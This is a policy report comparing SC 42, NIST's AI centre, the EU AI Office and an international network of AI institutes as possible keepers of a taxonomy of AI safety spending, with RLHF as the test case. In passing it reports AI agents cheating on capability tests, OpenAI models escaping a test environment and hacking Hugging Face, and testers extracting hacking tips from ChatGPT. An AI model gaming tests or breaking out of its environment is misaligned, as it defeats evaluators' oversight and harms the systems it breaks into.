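An auditor could ask SC 42 for a clarification to settle the dispute. The responsible group would have four weeks to answer after accepting the request. If it couldn't agree, the question would go to the committee's next meeting. ISO or IEC would publish the answer online, which would help other companies apply the rule the same way. But a clarification can't add or change a requirement. The group might confirm that the existing principle covered RLHF, but adding a formula for dividing the $200 million between safety and usefulness would take an amendment and new ballots.

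SC 42 could avoid some of this delay by publishing the taxonomy as a database, where it could change one entry without reopening the others. Under the default timetable, a change takes about six months, including eight weeks for comments and six weeks for a vote. Each change must meet the same voting thresholds as a full standard, so 13 countries could still block a decision on RLHF if all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did.

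A maintenance agency, a small group that ISO and IEC can appoint for a document that needs frequent changes, would suit disputed cases better. SC 42 would propose its members and could choose people with no financial stake in AI companies. Countries would vote on the general principles. The agency would apply them to RLHF and later cases if the boards overseeing ISO and IEC's technical work gave it that authority. It could probably rule within weeks, but the taxonomy would have to exist first, so a ruling on RLHF before the end of 2028 is unlikely.

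## Could NIST and its AI centre maintain it?

NIST, the US government's standards agency, can publish a definition without winning a vote of 49 countries, and it usually lets outsiders criticise a draft first. People well beyond the United States already use definitions from its AI guidance. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department and has to follow the president's orders. In September 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

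### Two organisations in one agency

NIST has worked on measurement since 1901. The House Science Committee (2026) describes its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness. NIST writes guidance but has no power to make AI companies follow it. Its Information Technology Laboratory does much of its work on AI vocabulary.

The AI centre is newer and tests advanced models with the help of the companies that make them. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) said the laboratory aims to change how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems, while the centre aims to support the adoption of American AI and track competition with China. The laboratory looks better suited to maintain a taxonomy of safety spending, though it would need the centre's knowledge of frontier models. The laboratory's aims are partly political too, since they include helping the United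 States "dominate" technical standards for AI.

### How NIST agrees on terms

NIST's best credential is its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing an AI system's risks. Congress ordered the framework, and NIST developed it with public and private input, according to NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. Roughly, a system is safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST took that definition from an international standards document. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and from SC 42's terminology standard, which makes the framework easier to use abroad.

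The second example is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker wants and how much the attacker knows. For instance, a poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from, while an evasion attack alters an input to fool a trained model. This taxonomy is more like a spending taxonomy than the framework is, because its users have to put real cases into categories.

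| Document | Public steps | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Request for information in July 2021, concept paper in December, drafts in March and August 2022, final text in January 2023 | 18 months |
| Supplement on generative AI | Draft in April 2024, final text in July | 3 months from the draft, 9 from the presidential order that requested it |
| Taxonomy of attacks | Drafts in October 2019 and March 2023, final text in January 2024, new edition in March 2025 | 51 months for the first edition, 14 more for the second |

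NIST was much faster when a president set a deadline. It also revised the attack taxonomy far sooner than the OECD usually revises the Frascati Manual. The new edition expanded and reorganised its coverage of attacks on generative AI, as a fast-moving field requires. NIST didn't have to recalculate any earlier figures, though, because nobody reports spending by type of attack.

The framework drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, a much wider group than the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum. A smaller group from NIST, Northeastern University and the AI security company Robust Intelligence wrote the attack taxonomy. This was a sensible way to bring in outside expertise, and it carried little risk because classifying an attack as poisoning rather than evasion doesn't make any company look better. Having a company co-write a definition of RLHF would be a more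 serious problem.

NIST also has experience with individual cases. Its National Vulnerability Database takes reports of software flaws, and NIST analysts add details such as a severity score and the type of weakness. A software company can ask NIST to reconsider. A body maintaining the taxonomy would do similar work on disputed budget items, though with far fewer cases. In early 2024, NIST sharply slowed its analysis and a large backlog built up, which it attributed partly to the growing number of flaws and partly to a change in support from other agencies. If rulings on the taxonomy were delayed in the same way, a company waiting for one on RLHF would have to file its figures in the meantime and would probably choose its own definition.

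NIST has less experience with budgets. The National Science Foundation and the Census Bureau run the American survey of business R&D, so NIST would have to borrow their statisticians or hire its own.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

The AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on the planned change. In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations in May 2026. NIST says the consortium will continue some of its earlier work but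 concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption.

The centre's mission has changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. Its evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre will also work with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI is the government's new abbreviation for AI).

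The mission leaves some room for other research, and the centre has studied how AI agents cheat on tests of their abilities. But a taxonomy built around demonstrable risks could easily exclude research into whether future models might deceive the people who oversee them. Funders looking for neglected work would want to see that category.

### Money, staff and agreements

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. In June 2026, NIST (2026) put the centre's funding at $11.0 million and described a plan to raise it to $28.0 million in 2027. If each specialist costs $300,000, the figure used earlier for the Frontier Model Forum, $11 million would pay for about 37 people and leave nothing for computing.

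The same budget request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. These programmes have a longer record of writing definitions than the centre does, and they could shrink while the centre grows.

The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. According to Axios, the centre then narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. NIST does not appear to have published a count of the staff the centre lost that year, but there was turnover at the top of the agency. In *NIST Announcements*, Burkhardt (2025), then NIST's acting director, listed six senior managers in acting posts that June, including the head of the office that coordinates standards. Turnover harms a taxonomy more than a single report, because someone has to remember why earlier cases were classified as they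 were.

The centre has access to unreleased models, which the OECD and SC 42 lack. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Under the agreements NIST described in March, developers also waive their terms of service so that the centre's staff can try to break the safeguards, and both sides can share the results confidentially.

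With this access, the centre could compare a model with and without its safeguards and learn a good deal about what safety training such as RLHF achieves. It would still need to see the company's accounts to learn what the training cost, but the announced agreements cover models and research.

### Who could bend its decisions?

Congress funds NIST, so a company can't threaten to withhold its fees as it could at the Forum. But a company could stop cooperating with the centre, because the agreements are voluntary. If a developer objected to how the centre classified RLHF, the centre would have to weigh an accurate label against early access to the developer's next model. The access matters more for national security, so officials might reasonably change the label.

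The centre could also come to share the companies' outlook, because its job is to be their main contact in government. One of its advisers, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. All this makes the centre more exposed to capture than a statistical agency would be, though none of it amounts to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

The centre's mission could create a conflict of interest even without lobbying by companies. It is instructed to guard against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. If a European regulator required developers to devote a minimum share of their spending to safety, and used NIST's definition of safety, the centre would be opposing the rule while helping to write the definition the rule relied on.

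This closeness has a good defence, because officials who never saw an unreleased model would know less about what they were classifying. In a keynote for an ANSI summit, Schlenoff described NIST as a "neutral convener" of people with different views about AI, and its consultations partly support that description. The centre received about 400 responses to its questions about securing AI agents. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how far AI increases what people can do. Academics and small developers can respond without paying a fee or joining a national committee, as they would have to at SC 42.

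Public comment gives outsiders a chance to catch a definition that favours the companies. It protects less well against the government, which can change NIST's instructions whatever the comments say. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework. In March 2026, NIST listed a revised framework among its upcoming work.

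A similar deletion from a spending taxonomy would change the figures. If $20 million of the invented company's $50 million for defences against misuse went to detecting misinformation, removing the misinformation category would cut the company's safety share from 15 percent to 13 percent.

Legislation could give the centre some protection. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section on the centre under the name it had at the time. A commerce secretary would find it harder to change a purpose written into law than one written on a website, though this would help only if Congress chose a purpose that suited the work.

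### The order to rename AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Technology companies signed a separate accord with the White House the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

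Trump had proposed the new name at the United Nations only about a week earlier. His followers then voted on his social media site, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order cites no other consultation. NIST, by contrast, had spent 18 months consulting on the vocabulary in its risk framework. It updated its main AI page the day after the order and is changing its other communications too, according to NIST's *Super intelligence*.

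The order did less damage than it might have because it gives "super intelligence" the meaning that US law already gave "artificial intelligence" and leaves existing laws, contracts and documents unchanged. If a taxonomy had used the old term, its maintainers could have added a note that the two terms meant the same thing, and every earlier figure would still have been comparable.

Even so, the government used both names for a while. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) tracked official pages and found that AI.gov used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and never used "super intelligence". By 29 October the site had dropped "AI" entirely. The White House also referred to the previous administration's "SI policies", and someone searching for the original documents under that name might not find them. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects that organisations will have to manage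 two vocabularies, because contracts, state laws and internal policies still refer to AI. The law firm Wiley says in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal terms may also diverge from those in international standards.

The new name causes a particular problem for safety spending, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge was about aligning such systems. On a federal form, "SI alignment" would mean aligning any AI. OpenAI could truthfully enter the cost of RLHF for an ordinary chatbot under that heading, and a reader might mistake it for progress on the pledge.

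Changing the definition would be worse than changing the name. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, spending on the excluded systems could disappear from any taxonomy tied to the federal term.

A taxonomy at NIST would therefore need protection from the start. Each category could have a permanent code number, so that renaming it wouldn't make it look like a new category. A university or another government could keep copies of every version. NIST's own work is generally free of copyright in the United States, which would let another body continue the taxonomy from the last good edition. This is an advantage over SC 42, whose standards ISO and IEC usually sell.

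### The test case at NIST

NIST would probably need a request from Congress or the commerce secretary before it took up safety spending. Its laboratory would then ask for information, write a draft with help from the centre, take comments and publish a final text. If the request came in January 2027, the rule on RLHF might be ready by October 2027 with a firm deadline, or by July 2028 if it took as long as the risk framework did. Companies, funders and academics could comment, but NIST staff would decide, and there is no obvious way to appeal.

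How much RLHF counted as safety work might depend on which part of NIST had more influence. RLHF can contribute to several of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and reliability. If the taxonomy counted all work toward these, the invented company could include its full $200 million of RLHF spending and report a safety share of 35 percent. The centre's focus on demonstrable risks would suggest a narrower rule. If a tenth of the company's comparisons concerned cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons, it would count only $20 million of that spending and report 17 percent.

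NIST could apply the finished rule to particular companies the way it handles software flaws. Analysts might answer a routine question within weeks and publish the result, if NIST had enough staff. The rule would be voluntary, but the government could make it a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. NIST says the centre already has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, evaluate AI during procurement.

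NIST could also prepare what it calls a "zero draft", a full draft standard that it writes with outside organisations and then hands to a private standards body to finish. If the United States took a zero draft on safety spending to SC 42, the draft might save some time, but other countries would still vote on it and NIST would no longer control the result.

Foreign developers with American customers would be the most likely to accept a ruling from NIST alone. Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France might report under NIST's taxonomy to win federal contracts, although Mistral would have to follow any different definition the EU adopted. Japanese companies might find the taxonomy fairly easy to adopt. Japan and Singapore have both published comparisons between their own AI guidance and NIST's risk framework, but they did so before the centre's mission changed in 2025.

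Chinese developers would almost certainly refuse to take part. The centre's mission refers to "adversary" AI systems, and it has assessed models from DeepSeek and Z.ai under that mission. It also works with American intelligence agencies, so a Chinese company would be very reluctant to show it a research budget. The two sides would also disagree about how to classify some RLHF. Chinese rules require chatbots to avoid some political content, and a Chinese developer could count training for that purpose as safety work. The AI Action Plan directs NIST to test Chinese models for the same behaviour, which the plan treats as censorship.

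## Could the EU AI Office maintain it?

The EU AI Office can question any developer that sells general-purpose AI models in Europe, including the Chinese companies that would refuse to deal with NIST. A developer that ignores or misleads it risks a large fine. But the Office can demand only the information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act, which doesn't require anyone to spend a particular amount on safety.

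### An office inside the Commission

The Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, oversees it. National regulators enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so one ruling would apply in all 27 member states. The Commission says the Office also promotes "an innovative ecosystem" for AI. As maintainer of the taxonomy, the Office would therefore classify the budgets of some European companies that it wants to see grow.

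The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's figures as reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models as 36. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027, if the budget allows. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's trouble recruiting to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent every member state.

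The EU budget funds the Office, and the Commission doesn't appear to publish a separate total for it. In a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the EU promised the Office "adequate resources", subject to the usual budget negotiations.

### What it has been able to demand since August 2026

The Office's main powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' obligations began. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three of them:

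- Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information from a developer.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, obtain access to source code and appoint independent experts to help.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph calculates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For models they were selling before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

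The July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but not these powers. It also gave the Office new powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU and "examine the books, data and other material" relevant to their work. Such an inspection is closer to an audit of a safety budget than an information request is. But officials can use what they find only to enforce the act, and American and Chinese developers probably keep most of their accounts outside the EU.

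The Office sent its first formal requests under Article 91 on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Office had contacted more companies in three weeks than had filed voluntary reports with the OECD in fifteen months.

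Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that selected developers of the most advanced models had to answer the Commission's questions about security. The questions covered how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. None of the reported questions asked what these practices cost.

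### Could it ask what safety costs?

Under Article 91, the Office can request only documents that the act already requires or information the Office needs to check compliance. The required documents would give the Office some of the information it needs for a taxonomy. Developers of the most capable models have to describe each model's "alignment and fine-tuning", which includes RLHF. The invented company would have to explain what its RLHF taught the model, but it would not have to disclose the $200 million it spent on that training.

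The Office could ask for the amount only if it had a reason connected with one of the act's obligations. The EU's code of practice might supply one, because its signatories promise enough money, staff and computing power to manage serious risks. Security spending would be the easiest to ask about because the act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately. If someone stole a model, the Office could reasonably ask what the developer had spent on protecting it.

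The Office would find it harder to justify asking about basic research, because the act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that this exemption made enforcement uncertain after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers interpretability studies on small models that it will never sell. The Office might then learn what developers spend on RLHF, which is used in products, but not what they spend on the fundamental research that funders most want to know about.

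Any figures would also stay largely secret, because Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Office could compare companies privately and perhaps publish a total for the industry, but that total would have the same limits as those from national R&D surveys.

### The form for training data

The act avoids the confidentiality problem in one case by requiring developers to publish the information themselves. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it, using a template the Office provides. This is the closest EU precedent for a common form on safety spending.

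The Office drafted the template after a public consultation in 2024 that drew about 430 responses. It published the final version on 24 July 2025, nine days before developers of new models had to start using it. The template separates public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Large developers have to name the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content taken.

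The form is much vaguer about quantities. For text, developers tick one of three bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a 10,000-fold range. On a spending form, a band that wide could include both $1 million and $10 billion.

Developers had wanted to protect trade secrets, while authors and publishers had wanted enough detail to tell whether a company had used their work. In July 2025, a coalition of rights holders' groups objected that the Commission's new measures, including the template, failed to protect them. The following summer, according to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including the summary. It was apparently checking whether they complied.

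The Office is testing its next form before making it compulsory. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk AI will have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. The Office drafted a template for these assessments with help from the EU's rights agency (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has asked for volunteer organisations to try the form. A form for safety spending would need a similar trial.

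Each template implements a duty that legislators had already created, but the act contains no duty to report safety spending. The Commission can update the act's list of required documents through a delegated act, a secondary rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It could try to add a spending breakdown to the list, but the power exists to keep up with "evolving technological developments", and a developer could argue in court that a budget is not a technological development. The Office would also receive the breakdown in confidence, so funders still couldn't use it.

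### How the Office wrote a code with the companies

The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, shows how the Office might draft a taxonomy. The Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process, which began in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts and finished the code in July 2025, about ten weeks late.

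Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this amounted to privileged access. They argued that other participants had far fewer chances to speak and that the companies had used their advantage to weaken the code. When the Commission set up the process, it had explained that it would hold the workshops because the developers would have to follow the code, and that all participants could read the minutes.

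Anyone drafting rules on safety spending would have to meet companies separately, because they won't discuss their budgets in front of competitors. But private meetings would also make it easiest for a company to argue for counting all of its RLHF as safety spending. Minutes are a weak safeguard unless they record what each company asked for. The chairs could publish those requests next to the changes they made, and offer funders and outside researchers the same number of meetings.

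Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not, as Christoph notes. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers that do not sign can expect more requests for information. The Office could use the same incentive to persuade companies to report their spending, although this would be weaker than a legal duty. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect".

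### The scientific panel

The act also provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the Office. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the first 60 members on 1 June, almost a year after the Commission invited applications. They serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires them to publish declarations of interest and bars them from working for an AI developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

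The panel is well qualified to consider the test case. Jacob Hilton, for example, co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on using RLHF to make language models follow instructions. Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the work on the code, is also a member. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or three closely associated countries, but the European Commission lists two Americans and a Chinese researcher. The Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting in October 2026 on recent cases of developers losing control of models.

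One of the panel's tasks is to help develop "tools and templates", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). These could include a form for safety spending. The Commission could also appoint a lead expert and two others to write an opinion on RLHF. The panel's secretariat would publish the opinion, except for any confidential parts.

The panel cannot make binding decisions, however. If its experts needed a company's records, a third of the members (20 of the 60) would have to support the request, and the Office could still refuse it. Even when a majority votes to issue a formal warning about a dangerous model, the Office decides whether to act. The Office could also reject the panel's opinion on RLHF. But the panel would still have some influence, because officials would find it awkward to favour a company against the published reasoning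 of independent experts.

People outside the panel can also give their views. If at least three members ask, the chair can arrange a public-interest hearing with companies, charities or researchers, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. There is also an Advisory Forum for industry, civil society and academia. Uuk reports that in November it elected one co-chair from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company.

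### The European standards committee

The Commission could ask Europe's standards organisations to write the definitions instead. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, have a joint AI committee called JTC 21. Once the Commission accepts one of the committee's standards, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the act. If the act ever required developers to report safety spending, they would have a strong reason to follow a European standard on it.

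The committee has been slow, though. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, but the standards were late. The European Parliament and Council cited the delay when they postponed the main rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. If a law on safety spending relied on a standard from the same committee, legislators might have to postpone that law too.

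JTC 21 has little to build on because its current work concerns high-risk systems, not frontier developers' research budgets. It is also open to industry influence. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count in January 2025, more than half of its members worked for companies or consultancies. National delegations vote on its standards much as they do at SC 42, but China and the United States have no vote.

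### Strong powers and a small staff

The Office is better protected against capture than most of the other candidates. Like NIST, it doesn't depend on developers for its budget. Developers must also give it access to their models when it uses its formal powers, whereas NIST's centre relies on their goodwill for access. Meta, for example, has to answer the Office's questions even though it stayed out of the OECD's reports and the code of practice.

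The companies' main advantage is their larger staffs. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of ten to classify safety budgets would require about a quarter of the current safety unit's staff. Moving them this year would be hard to justify, because the Commission is asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents.

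A small staff would also struggle to check the figures. Pour Demain and other organisations wrote to EU leaders in November that the strictest obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify those claims. The European Commission calls its technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" before using formal powers. These discussions are a sensible way to learn how a company keeps its accounts, but they risk cultural capture.

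The Office also answers to politicians. According to Uuk, fears about Europe's competitiveness have slowed the AI Act, while Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, has criticised its enforcement as too weak. The Commission could find it difficult to defend a strict definition that made Mistral look careless or became an issue in trade talks with the United States. Because the Office is not independent of the Commission, its officials could not insist on publishing such a definition.

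The United States is unlikely to accept a taxonomy maintained by the Office. Virkkunen has acknowledged that Washington opposes international AI rules, and NIST's centre has instructions to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. China would have no say in the definition, although DeepSeek would have to apply it if the EU made it a condition of selling in the EU. The Office could still influence practice elsewhere without either government's agreement, because a developer that had prepared a spending breakdown for Brussels could give the same figures to a funder or another regulator with very little extra work.

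### The test case at the AI Office

Office staff would probably draft the rule on RLHF, with an opinion from the panel, and the Commission would approve anything binding. A developer could challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts. How long the process takes depends on the legal route, and the estimates below assume the Office has the staff to begin.

| Route | Likely time | Who would have to report | Who would see the figures |
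| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information requests | A few months | The companies that the Office asks | The Office |
| New section in the code of practice | About nine months, as for the first code | Companies that sign | The public, if signatories agree |
| Delegated act adding to the list of documents | Perhaps a year, plus any court case | All developers the new rule covers | The Office |
| Change to the AI Act | Eight months to more than three years | All developers the new law covers | The public, if the law requires it |

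The time range for changing the act is based on how long the original act and the Omnibus took. The original took more than three years from proposal to law. The Omnibus took about eight months, from November 2025 until it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus was unusually quick, and companies had wanted many of its changes. They would be more likely to resist a duty to publish their safety budgets.

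The Omnibus's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, also contain two hints about how EU lawyers might classify RLHF, though neither was written with budgets in mind. One lists "refusal training" among the safeguards against AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. If the Office counted only that kind of training, the invented company could include only its comparisons about harmful requests, which gives the 21 percent share calculated earlier.

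Under the other recital, a component of a product has a "safety function" if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. This excludes components meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or better performance. RLHF serves both kinds of purpose, so a company could argue that it isn't solely for user assistance and report the full 35 percent. As with a "main purpose" rule at SC 42, the result would depend on how companies described their intentions, so the Office would need a rule for dividing mixed work.

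The AI Office could start by asking a few of the largest developers for their safety spending with and without RLHF, and for the records they used to divide it. If it sent the request in January 2027, it might have answers by the summer. It could use them to write and publish a better rule, but it would have to keep each company's figures confidential.

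## Could the network of AI safety institutes maintain it?

The United States and the EU are unlikely to accept a taxonomy from each other, but both belong to the Network, a group of ten public bodies that study and test advanced AI. Its members finished their first guidance document about seven months after the meeting that led to it, much faster than SC 42 usually writes a standard. However, that document covers testing AI models, and the Network appears to have no staff, money or legal powers of its own.

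### Ten members and a coordinator

The US AI centre, since renamed, founded the Network in November 2024. The other members are from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The UK became coordinator in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the job as helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI. It mentions no secretariat, budget or legal personality (the standing to hire people and sign contracts in the Network's own name).

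A group can publish occasional guidance without any of these, but it would struggle to maintain a taxonomy. A developer that wanted a confidentiality agreement before sharing its safety budget would have to sign one with a member government. Someone would also have to keep the old rulings and recalculate earlier figures. The UK institute has described itself as coordinator "in 2026", so it is unclear who would do that work in 2028.

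### A name without "safety"

The members confirmed the Network's new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The official reason was that their priorities had evolved and that the science of measurement had to keep pace with AI. The new name omits the word "safety", as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. Two members had already dropped the word from their own names. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on national security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The US centre changed its name that June.

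A sceptic could say the Network changed its name to keep the United States in the group. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives this some support, because it lists the American aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. A kinder explanation is that the members mostly worked together on measurement anyway, so the new name is more accurate. Canada and Singapore still have "safety" in their institutes' names. Whatever the reason for the change, the members would have to define "safety" to maintain a taxonomy of safety spending, just after agreeing to drop the word from the Network's name.

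### What the members have agreed

The Network published its first list of agreed practices on 13 February 2026, about ten weeks after San Diego. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe each test separately and say how uncertain the results are. The advice is sound, but it was fairly easy to agree on because none of it makes a company or a country look bad.

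The members also listed five questions they had not settled. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three national institutes had published their own answers by July. The last column of the table gives a similar question that a spending taxonomy would raise.

| Question left open in February | Answer listed by July | Similar question about spending |
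| --- | --- | --- |
| Should a test start from a theory of how the AI could cause harm? | None | Must a company name the harm that a project reduces? |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are short? | A paper from France | Which categories should a small company report? |
| What information should evaluators share? | A paper from Canada | Which project details should stay private? |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None | How far may a company adapt the form? |
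| How should evaluators test whole systems as well as models? | A paper from Singapore | Does safety work on a product built around a model count? |

Most discouragingly, the members could not agree even on how closely evaluators should follow a common template for test results.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a longer guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that software grades, usually with another AI model as the judge. The members left out six other kinds of evaluation, including attacks on a model's safeguards and tests of AI agents. They also left out how to build a new test or interpret the results.

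They also had a draft to start from, because NIST had recently written guidance on almost the same subject. The Network's guide refers readers to that guidance throughout, and NIST noted that the February consensus reflected many of its centre's efforts. Büthe and Mattli found a similar advantage for countries that prepared early. If the United States or the UK arrived with a finished taxonomy of safety spending, the others would probably edit it rather than start afresh.

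The guide's glossary is more encouraging. It defines more than 20 terms, some of which the members had been using differently. For instance, the Network uses "capability elicitation" for drawing out a model's full abilities, while NIST uses "performance optimisation". The drafters chose one term and noted the other. They did much the same with "evaluation", which some people use for a single test and others for a whole round of testing. A taxonomy needs many small decisions like these. But no company's reputation depended on the glossary's decisions, and it has no entry for "safety" or "alignment".

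### The UK institute's expertise

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, is probably the Network's strongest member. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while NIST put its own centre's 2026 funding at $11 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, partly to develop technical standards.

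The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000. Paying ten people that much would cost £1.45 million a year, about 2 percent of the institute's annual funding, so it could afford a classification team. Some of its researchers already know a good deal about safety training because they try to defeat it. They took about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT. The institute would still have to hire people who understand company accounts.

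The institute has also had to classify its own work. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, separates research into risks from research into solutions. The solutions have three headings:

- Safeguards stop people from misusing or attacking an AI system.
- Control limits the damage an AI system could do even if it tried to cause harm.
- Alignment aims to produce AI systems that do not try.

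These headings group work by its purpose, so one technique can appear under several of them. The institute's "Capabilities Post-Training" researchers use methods such as reinforcement learning to make models perform as well as possible. Their software agent had the best score on a public test of hacking skills when the agenda came out. A company would normally call this capability research, but the institute counts it as research into risks because testers who see only a model's ordinary performance may underestimate how dangerous it could be.

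Sorting by purpose works well for an institute that has no models to sell. A frontier developer usually has two purposes at once, so it could describe a coding project as an effort to learn how dangerous its model might become. The headings also overlap. Training models to refuse harmful requests appears under safeguards, cyber misuse and criminal misuse. This overlap is harmless in a research agenda, but a company that budgeted under the same headings could count the same spending three times.

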